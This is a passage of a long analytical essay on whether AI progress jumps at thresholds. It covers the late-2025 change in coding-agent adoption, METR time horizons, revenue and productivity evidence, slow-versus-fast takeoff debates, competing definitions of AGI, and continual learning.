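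The break is narrower than a jump in general intelligence. The three measures that show it mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Performance on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, improved at a constant rate. Developers also changed several things within a few months, including how much computation models use when answering, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

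Of the advances in this history, reasoning models come closest to the universality that the proofs describe, because they rely on writing out intermediate steps. Earlier transformers could also write out steps and were just as universal in principle. The gain came from training models to use the steps well and from using more computation.

### What programmers reported in late 2025

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that people should expect a decade of agents rather than a year, because the agents of the time lacked memory and couldn't use a computer reliably. But The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he soon went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% in December. He thought the models had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

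Karpathy put it more strongly in February, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026): "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He also mentioned "a number of asterisks". In his earlier account, he warned that agents still made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He also said the main effect was that he could attempt more things, rather than do the same work faster.

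Other programmers noticed a change at about the same time. Adam Tornhill, quoted in Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026), stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. LeadDev quotes Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, calling the November and December releases the tipping point. But *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* describes two steps, one in the summer of 2025 and one in December and January, and estimates that agents' share of its author's coding effort rose from 20% in August to 60%.

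The accounts differ slightly about which models were responsible. Nearly all name Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late November. Willison at first also named OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December, and a later page on his site names GPT-5.1. In January he described the change as models getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". By this description, usefulness jumped while capability improved gradually.

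### Whether capability jumped

METR's time horizons support Willison on that point. Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5, which had a horizon of 3.6 hours. METR had estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, and at that rate Opus 4.5 should have reached about 6.4 hours. It reached 5.3 hours, slightly below the trend.

The next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, was further from the trend. It appeared in early February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours, when the same trend from Opus 4.5 would have given about 8. That put it less than three months ahead of schedule, and METR's estimate is so uncertain that it may not have been ahead at all. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. As her title suggests, that soon looked too low. But a trend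 somewhat faster than expected is different from a jump in November.

A benchmark could miss the relevant improvement. Karpathy stressed coherence and tenacity over long tasks, and METR's tests included few very long tasks. Agents also depend on the software around the model, which lets it search files, run tests and try again. A better model and better software may help more together than either does separately, and a test of the model alone wouldn't show that combined gain.

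### Usage and revenue

Coding agents leave traces in public software projects, such as instruction files or a note that names the agent as co-author. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched for these traces in 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. By late February 2026, between 22% and 29% of the projects had used an agent. Adoption sped up in late February 2025, when Anthropic first released Claude Code, and again in mid-May as competitors appeared. Its growth slowed from September to December, then picked up sharply at the start of 2026.

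The last bend fits what programmers reported a few weeks later. Fowler suggests that the Christmas break partly explains both the delay and how sudden the change felt, because it gave people who had been too busy at work a couple of weeks to try the new models. Many of them may have discovered several months of progress at once.

A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), compared older projects with ones that began after late August 2025. It found traces of agents in 72% of the newer projects and 26% of the older ones. Among projects with visible AI-assisted changes, the median share of such changes was close to 30% in the newer group and 10% in the older. Many of the newer projects are about AI agents, though, so they don't represent software as a whole. Amplifying (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent proposed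 changes on GitHub as of December 1, 2026, and found an agent's mark on 17.8% of them. All these counts miss agent use by people who turn the marks off.

Use of agents inside OpenAI grew throughout 2026 rather than in one step. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used agents only modestly in January, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices. Agents worked fewer total hours than the human researchers until June, and three times as many by mid-August.

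The most dramatic change is in revenue. You and Bye combine OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue so that customers switching between the two don't count as growth.

| Date | Combined annual rate of revenue | Growth since the previous row, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |

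Growth normally slows as companies get bigger, so You and Bye call the acceleration astonishing. One of their explanations is that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Opus 4.5, much as language models had with ChatGPT.

However, the discontinuity was small. If the growth rate of 2025 had continued, the two companies would have reached about $79 billion a year by August. The actual figure, $105 billion, was a little over two months ahead of that path. Anthropic alone, whose annual rate went from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in seven months, was about four months ahead of its 2025 path. Because the industry is growing so fast, the two companies' short combined lead still amounted to $26 billion a year.

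Anthropic's acceleration also came after a slowdown. Epoch AI had noted that after July 2025 the company's revenue was growing sevenfold a year, down from tenfold before. Claude Code's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by the following February, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The product had been on sale for less than a year, so it was already growing very fast before Opus 4.5.

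Anthropic's revenue growth surged in the second quarter of 2026 and slowed in the third. Fortune (2026) reports that revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an average gain of 82% a quarter. It then rose 144% in a single quarter, to over $11.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose 47%, according to the research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, which cites the company's filing to go public. At that pace, revenue would grow 4.6-fold in a year, about the two companies' combined rate in 2025.

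Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness. It includes what customers spend on experiments that fail and leaves out any value they get beyond the price. Anthropic and OpenAI also calculate it differently, since Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

### Productivity experiments

Experiments should measure usefulness more directly, because they compare the same kind of work with and without AI. Early results varied widely. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a trial in which programmers with GitHub's Copilot finished a small, standard task 56% faster, and another in which productivity rose by an average of 26% among 4,867 developers at large companies. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

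METR tested that kind of person in a trial in early 2025. Experienced developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Its report, METR (2026), estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because people had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

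The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so the true speedup was probably larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speedup of about 20% when it deliberately favors high estimates. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some developers away. The experiment shows that AI probably went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up in less than a year. It can't show whether the change came in November, because METR didn't compare the weeks before Opus 4.5 with the weeks after.

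Surveys suggest a large but less abrupt gain. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI multiplied the value of their work. The median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. They gave a higher figure, 3, for the increase in their speed, perhaps because they use AI for many tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR suspects that even the answers about value are too high. It was able to inspect the work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

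Anthropic employees merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output, but he assumes that code quality stayed the same, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Results elsewhere vary widely. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites an August 2026 McKinsey study in which 25% of organizations reported that productivity had at least doubled and 30% reported that it had fallen.

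### A jump in usefulness without a jump in capability

On the available measures, capability didn't jump in late 2025. Usefulness did rise unusually quickly, within weeks for programmers like Karpathy and over about six months for the industry. The change can fairly be called a jump for those programmers, but across the industry usefulness was already rising, and the sharp speedup added the equivalent of a few months of earlier growth.

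The most likely explanation is that agents became reliable enough for their work to be worth checking, so programmers had a reason to reorganize their own work around agents. Programmers with easy tasks and good automatic tests would reach that point first, which would explain why some saw a change in the summer and others in December. Publicity, better tools and the Christmas break probably made the change more abrupt.

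This is good evidence for payoff thresholds but weak evidence for a universality threshold. The agents became much more valuable in one occupation, where mistakes are relatively easy to detect, but they didn't suddenly become able to learn every job. You and Bye expect that sustaining this pace of growth will require AI to cross more thresholds of this kind, such as undertaking large projects or automating office work outside programming.

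## Whether AI transforms the economy before it is fully general

Coding agents changed how many programmers work long before AI could do most other jobs. Several forecasters expect AI to transform the whole economy in the same way, while it is still well short of AGI. The term "transformative AI" exists partly to allow for this possibility. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a less restrictive term than AGI because AI might have most of its effect through a few fields. For example, an AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could greatly speed up technological progress even if it lacked many other human abilities.

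Since people could argue endlessly about what is comparable to the industrial revolution, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. An AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that then drives such a change.
- It can do, without help and at a similar cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
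- It is itself the technology that drives the change, perhaps in surveillance or weapons.

An AI that could do most jobs would be nearly general, but one that replaced the scientists in a single important field might not be.

### Drexler's services and Christiano's forecast

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI might have large effects before any single system is fully general. Developing AI consists of many separate tasks, which developers can automate one by one, each time speeding up the rest of the work. Eventually these automated services could produce a new service for almost any job a customer wanted done. The collection would then be general, even if no single system was. Drexler thought one agent able to do everything and redesign itself would be harder to build and would offer customers little they couldn't already buy. He therefore expected such agents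 to arrive, if at all, in a world that already had superhuman AI services.

His example is a superhuman translator, which might need to know a lot about history and chemistry but would gain nothing from also being an AI developer, because its job is finished once it has turned one text into another. Such a system doesn't have to learn on the job either. The makers of self-driving cars, for example, can pool millions of miles of experience a day, train a better driver centrally and send it to every car.

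Drexler was largely right about learning, since companies still train models centrally and the models learn little while in use. He was less right about breadth. He thought the best way to get broad abilities was to combine narrower systems, but today a single model can write code, translate and prove theorems.

Christiano argued that a worse version of AGI is easier to build than a good one and would have almost as large an effect. In 2018 he expected AI capable of raising economic growth to perhaps 50% a year to arrive some years before AI capable of raising it to 100%. Weaker AI would therefore have already transformed the world by the time the most powerful AI appeared.

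### The output-doubling test

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. He also expected output to double over eight years, which takes growth of about 9% a year, before it doubles in two. AI Impacts checked this general pattern against estimates of past output, and the exceptions it found were thousands of years ago. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries and "moderate" for one that lasts months or years, so much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate to Bostrom.

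*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI can fail the test even if it improves steadily. When AI accounts for 1% of output, tripling its contribution raises the total by only 2%. That contribution could keep tripling for years with little effect on growth, and then dominate the economy soon afterward.

A comment on that post, evidently by Christiano, turns this into a simple model. Suppose AI substitutes perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output starts at *a* and grows *g*-fold in a year. The total goes from 1 + *a* to 1 + *ga*, so it doubles when *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). The table shows how much the total grew over the four years before that point.

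| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% of human output | 2.9-fold |
| 3-fold | 100% | 2.0-fold |
| 4-fold | 50% | 1.5-fold |
| 5-fold | 33% | 1.3-fold |

If human output also grows by 3% a year, the dividing line is about 3.2-fold growth. Above it, takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI stays on its trend.

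People and AI often make each other more productive, so together they should produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. This brings some of the gains forward and makes a slow takeoff more likely. One commenter gives perhaps a 30% chance that AI's weakness at long tasks is enough by itself to make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter replied that people will add so little to what AI can do alone that the effect can be ignored.

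Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance when he proposed the test, and the comment raises this to 40–50%. But nearly all of that probability is on outcomes close to the dividing line, with less than 10% on an abrupt leap. According to the comment, the biggest question is probably how much revenue AI will generate before it becomes transformative. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars, a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counts as slow or fast depends heavily on how one values AI investments that haven't paid off yet.

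### Yudkowsky on regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky doubts that weaker AI will noticeably raise economic output. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says that anyone who wants to double world output could start by opening borders and building houses. Both are largely illegal, and he expects it to be illegal for AI to build houses too. Perfect machine translation would do little for trade or hiring across borders, because language is only one of the barriers. Even an AI that drove perfectly well would need legal permission to use the roads.

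Yudkowsky also expects prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. Economic output would therefore stay close to its trend until some laboratory built an AI powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. He thought of one exception, in which a language model persuades voters on Twitter to accept open borders and new housing. World output could then double in four years, though he didn't think this would save anyone from the more powerful AI that came later.

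Christiano answered that speed of deployment also comes in degrees. Current AI takes a long time to deploy, very powerful AI will take little time, and AI between the two will take a moderate amount. Yudkowsky replied that most of the delay comes from companies and governments, so better technology won't necessarily shorten it.

Suppose that full adoption of some AI would double world output, and that ordinary growth of 3% a year continues. Ordinary growth adds 13% over four years, so for output to double in that time, AI has to add a further 78% on top of that, which requires more than three-quarters of the adoption to happen within the four years. If adoption proceeds evenly over 20 years instead, output rises by 35% in the first four, or nearly 8% a year. That is much faster than ordinary growth but still far short of Christiano's four-year doubling.

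The test therefore measures how quickly people adopt AI as well as how quickly AI improves. Astral Codex Ten reports that in Davidson's model, which assumes no sudden breakthrough, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. Few industries have reorganized that quickly, so adoption could lag behind.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a milestone

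The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky that adoption is slow, but they expect no sudden ending. *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) contrasts AGI with the first atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it affected the world immediately. They think that if a company announced it had built AGI, people could doubt the claim and the world would not change immediately.

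Their argument begins with the difference between an AI's abilities and its effects. A general model has to become a product for a particular kind of work. Companies then have to train staff and change how they operate, and governments have to settle what the law allows. People do all of this at roughly the speed they always have. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread. Even during the industrial revolution, average growth stayed below 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted.

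This also makes AGI hard to define. In 2018, OpenAI defined it as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor like this definition's focus on effects but say it describes the state of the world, so nobody could test for it in a laboratory. However capable an AI is, it can't do everything a medical researcher does unless society lets it run large experiments on patients. A system can meet a definition based on test scores, though, without being very useful. A future version of OpenAI's o3 would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess program, but it might still fail at many ordinary jobs.

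Like Karnofsky, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have transformative effects long before it is humanlike in every respect. Their reason is that AI is already superhuman at some things but lacks a toddler's understanding of other things. Unlike Christiano, they expect the effects to be spread over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also stresses this timescale in its summary of their longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology*.

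They apply the same reasoning to jobs and to competition between countries. When AI makes a task cheap, that task is worth less, and people move to tasks that AI can't yet do. They think a country that builds AGI first gains little, because rivals soon learn to build it too. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in AI models, and thought that America's real advantage was its wider use of cloud computing and its better-trained workforce.

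They allow for thresholds within particular kinds of work. A product might become good enough to automate most of one job years before anything similar happens in another. But they reject the idea of a single level of ability at which all of these changes happen together. Their argument is weakest where AI needs little adaptation to each new use, because much of the historical delay came from adapting machines to people's jobs. They also admit that self-improving AI could cause some sudden effects, but regard this as a separate question from whether it is AGI.

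### Cotra's replies

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed how much the outside world can slow AI down. Narayanan argued that an AI has to learn a job largely by doing it inside real organizations, where mistakes have serious consequences and people don't want to be test subjects. Cotra asked what would happen if skills learned in games, code and simulations carried over to that kind of work. For example, after ten million practice runs on video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples to learn law, instead of ten million. Narayanan agreed that this kind of transfer would count heavily against his view.

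They also disagreed about why agents were unreliable. Narayanan saw a gap between what models could do and how consistently they did it, and thought it would probably take a long time to close. Cotra thought models mainly lacked one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples, and that agents could become more reliable at many jobs at once if those abilities reached human level.

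Cotra worried most that the effects would come late. AI companies might sell just enough to keep investors interested and use their best systems mostly for AI research, rather than perfect a personal assistant that would be much easier to build once that research succeeded. The public would then see little change until AI was far more capable than the products people were used to.

Davidson's model shows why research could be an attractive use of AI. Suppose that by the time AGI arrives, doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 4 million researcher-years. A tenth of the computing power used to train an AI could then run about 100 million copies of it, each doing a researcher's work. Together they would complete the first doubling in about two weeks; Davidson's own rough estimate was a month. The calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without waiting for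 experiments or new chips, which is doubtful.

Cotra also said that slow adopters determine when AI has taken the last job, but not where it first causes serious harm. A criminal won't wait for a regulator's approval, as a hospital might. In response, Narayanan proposed measuring whether better AI helps attackers more than defenders. He wanted regular contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran until 2016. In that contest, programs had to protect a complex system against other programs, so defenses had to work in seconds instead of days. He said that if attackers were pulling ahead as AI improved, that would suggest developers should consider slowing down at some level of ability.

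Narayanan still expected gradual change outside the AI companies, whatever happened inside them. He said he would change his mind substantially if AI companies began deferring to their own systems on a broad range of decisions, including what to buy and how to manage teams. A general-purpose assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights by 2026 would also be a big shift.

Writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2026, Cotra says that people on both sides now expect something called AGI quite soon but still disagree about what it will do. She suggests imagining that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028, and asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields like batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year.

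People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI research would speed up first, with little visible change in physical technology, and that centuries of progress would follow within months or even days. Those who expect a slow takeoff think AI must also automate the factories that make its chips and robots. This would take longer and be visible earlier, but the world would still become unrecognizable within years. Skeptics think automated research might speed up progress modestly, or only prevent a slowdown. In the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the world will have made something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050, rather than 25.

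The disagreement isn't mainly about jumps in ability. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the *AI 2027* forecasters say they also expect continuous progress, but think it will accelerate rapidly when AI automates AI research.

People disagree just as sharply about physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI and robots could keep their own mines, power plants and chip factories running if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within 10 years. Lee gives a median of 50 years and less than a 10% chance within 20. Six years earlier, he had visited a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, but they still aren't common, probably because of repairs, supervision and thin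 profits. Cotra replies that robots mainly need better brains to be useful, and that AI progress could supply these quite suddenly.

### The economy up to December 2026

World output hasn't come close to doubling in four years. It grew by a little over 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. To double over the four years ending in 2026, it would have had to grow by about 80% in 2026 alone. An eight-year doubling would also be new, since the fastest sustained growth on record, from 1950 to 1973, was about 5% a year by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates.

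The AI industry is still too small to move world output much. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose by $75 billion between the start of 2026 and August, which is less than 0.1% of world output. Customers may get more value than they pay for, but even if they got ten times as much, and none of it replaced earlier purchases, the increase would add less than 1% to output. This is the early part of the curve in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, where AI's contribution keeps multiplying but total output hardly changes. Ordinary growth figures are therefore a poor measure of how fast AI is improving.

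### Mathematics and scientific research

Some fields have changed much faster than the economy. In mathematics, AI can now help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. Hindustan Times reported that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a month after an OpenAI model proved a weaker form of it.

Mathematics has few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A computer can check a proof, a failed attempt harms nobody, and no regulator has to approve a theorem. Mathematics also employs few people, so the change has hardly any immediate effect on economic output. But these results count against the idea that AI must be fully general to have a large effect on a field, because the models that produced them still learn poorly on the job.

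Science as a whole is further from the change Karnofsky described. His first description requires an AI that can do everything human scientists do, without help. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours, even though most AI research takes place on computers. His second description covers most of the world's jobs, many of which are physical, and Cotra grants in Cotra and Lee that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful.

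Experiments also take time, however good the ideas behind them. If building and testing take half a project's time, and AI does the rest instantly, the project finishes twice as fast. By Cotra's measure, that is two years of progress per calendar year, far short of the centuries some people expect from a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor are even more doubtful, because they don't think a shortage of new findings is holding science back.

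Astral Codex Ten illustrates the skeptics' case by imagining that someone sent the plans for a stealth bomber back to ancient Rome. Even if the Romans understood the plans perfectly, they would need centuries to build the coal, steel, plastics and microchip industries the bomber requires. The usual reply is that a superintelligent AI would find a shortcut, perhaps by retooling existing factories or engineering microbes to do the building. Nobody can yet check this reply, because it depends on what an AI much cleverer than people could invent.

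### What the forecasts got right so far

AI has become far more capable while economic output has stayed near its trend. Yudkowsky predicted roughly this for the current stage, and so did Narayanan and Kapoor, so it can't show which of them is right about what comes next. Yudkowsky expects the quiet period to end abruptly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change.

The details favor each of them on different points. Programmers don't need a regulator's permission to use AI, yet 30% of the organizations in McKinsey's August 2026 study of coding agents said that productivity had fallen. This suggests that much of the delay comes from changing how firms work rather than from the regulators Yudkowsky blames. But the decades Narayanan and Kapoor predict look too long for programming, where many people changed how they work within a year or two. Cotra's prediction that companies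 would neglect products has held up poorly, given how fast they have sold coding agents. But OpenAI's heavy use of agents for its own research is what she expected. That use is also a step toward the evidence that Narayanan said would change his mind, though it falls short because doing research tasks is different from managing budgets and teams.

Karnofsky and Drexler were right that AI would have large effects in some fields before any system matched people at everything. None of those effects is yet comparable to the industrial revolution.

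Christiano's condition has not begun to be met. Revenue is its most promising early sign, and he may have been right to call it the biggest question. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion, about 0.1% of world output. When the figure was nearer $60 billion, Second Thoughts called it extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low given what the models' test scores seemed to imply. If it quadrupled every year from August 2026, it would pass $1 trillion in the spring of 2028 and $10 trillion near the end of 2029. Fourfold growth is also above the simple model's dividing line of 3.2, so revenue could keep rising very fast while output still failed the test.

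Christiano's forecast could still prove right because output hasn't doubled in a single year either, but the time left for a slow takeoff depends on when the most powerful AI arrives. If output first doubles within one year in 2031, it must grow by an average of 19% a year from 2027 through 2030 for him to be right. If that happens in the 2040s instead, there is plenty of time for AI to spread through the economy first. Rapid progress in AI therefore makes his forecast about output less likely to come true, even though imperfect general systems have become useful early, as he expected.

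## Where the threshold might lie

Computers passed the formal threshold of universality in the 1940s without gaining any ability to learn, so anyone who expects a jump from AI must place the threshold elsewhere. Six candidates are an unlimited time horizon, the drop-in remote worker, AGI as people define it, learning on the job, AI that automates AI research, and AI that no longer needs people to keep it running.

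### AGI by definition

AGI is the obvious candidate for the threshold, but people define it differently. OpenAI defines it in terms of economically valuable work, whereas the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton defines it as AI that is at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. To the AI researcher François Chollet, it is a system that efficiently learns skills outside its training data. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings.

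Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that these differences used to matter less. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Instead its abilities are jagged, meaning it is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. It could therefore meet the definitions years apart.

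Suppose an AI has ten abilities that start at 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 100% of the human level, and each gains 10 percentage points a year. The AI matches people at six of the ten after five years, at nine after eight years and at all ten after nine years, when its best ability is at 190%. If all ten had started at the average, 55%, it would have matched people at everything after four and a half years, but with uneven abilities no single year stands out as the arrival of AGI.

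Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was a decade or more away. She advises anyone who predicts a sudden change to name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. The milestones she suggests include AI as adaptable as people, fully automated AI research and self-sufficient AI.

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compared four prominent definitions of AGI in the spring of 2026 and concluded that AI met none of them. AI was still worse than almost everyone at jobs like organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or running a vending machine while someone tried to cheat it. Todd admits that generality and skill are both continuous, so any line is arbitrary. But he would draw it at the human level, because an AI that can do almost everything people do is an extra worker rather than a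 tool.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn a definition of AGI into a measurement. It defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, adapted psychologists' tests for each, and made each ability worth up to 10 points.

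| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the official page by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between their releases, and at that pace it would reach 100 in early 2029. However, the score for storing new memories didn't change, so the trend in the total is a poor guide to when AI will have all ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. *Definitional alignment before capability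 alignment*, a 2026 comparison of AGI definitions, therefore counts a model as passing the test only if it matches people across all ten abilities.

A strong ability in an AI system can partly mask a weak one. For example, developers make up for missing long-term memory by putting an entire codebase into the model's prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions". They expect this one to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context, because long prompts are expensive and overload the model's attention.

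They also say that their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. If usefulness did jump at 100%, the cause would probably be the last missing ability, which had been holding back the others as weak links do in an economy. A forecaster would then learn more by watching that ability than by watching the total score.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, divides AGI into stages instead of setting a single threshold. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026, he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of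 minimal AGI by 2028 and called it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Shane Legg brought his forecast forward on November 25 (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). He now puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65% (Digg, "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot", November 2026). If full AGI arrives several years after minimal AGI, usefulness has time to rise gradually in between.

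The best models are not yet good substitutes for an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its staff.

### Continual learning

Continual learning means getting lastingly better at a job through experience, as human employees do. After spending more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became convinced that this was the main thing AI lacked. He rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying a transcript or choosing clips. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraph, its next suggestions improved, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned.

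Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, compared teaching current AI through written instructions to teaching the saxophone through notes. Each student makes one attempt, then the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying. However good the notes were, no student would learn to play this way. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He expected a "huge discontinuity" in AI's value once it could learn on the job.

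His two reasons were that AI could finally fill whole jobs and that its copies could pool their experience. If 10,000 copies each work 2,000 hours a year, together they gain as much experience in a year as one person would in 10,000 years. But experience probably has diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in experience halves an AI's error rate, the first 1,000 copies cut it to an eighth of a single copy's, and adding the other 9,000 only cuts it to a sixteenth. In December 2025, Patel similarly suggested that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand much less.

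Patel expected the discontinuity to arrive gradually, because companies compete to release any innovation quickly and would put out broken early versions first. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. By December he expected a still more gradual path. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) compared continual learning with learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 could already do in 2020 and which researchers were still improving five years later. Patel predicted that some company would announce continual learning in 2026 but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He also expected rivals to copy the first version, which would keep its inventor from dominating the market.

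A gradual solution can still produce a steep rise in value. Suppose an AI starts a job at 60% of an experienced worker's quality, and an employer will use it only above 70%. Each month it gains 3 points from feedback and keeps a share *r* of what it had learned before. Its total gain then levels off at 3/(1 − *r*) points.

| Share retained each month | Points learned in the long run | Final quality |
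|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 63% |
| 50% | 6 | 66% |
| 70% | 10 | 70% |
| 80% | 15 | 75% |
| 90% | 30 | 90% |

The employer gets nothing from the first 70 points of progress in retention and a great deal from the next 20. Employers whose jobs have a lower standard would benefit sooner, so early versions should find some customers. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site similarly argued that there will in practice be a threshold for how good continual learning has to be, because automating all of a complicated job is worth far more than automating 90 to 99% of it.

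Patel cited AI companies' spending as evidence that they were far from solving the problem. They paid for practice environments in which models rehearsed particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, which he argued would be a waste if models were about to learn such things by themselves. He accepted that it is cheaper to teach the use of common tools once, centrally, than to have every copy learn it, but not that this applies to the many small skills that belong to one workplace. He gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this, but nobody would build a training program for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task.

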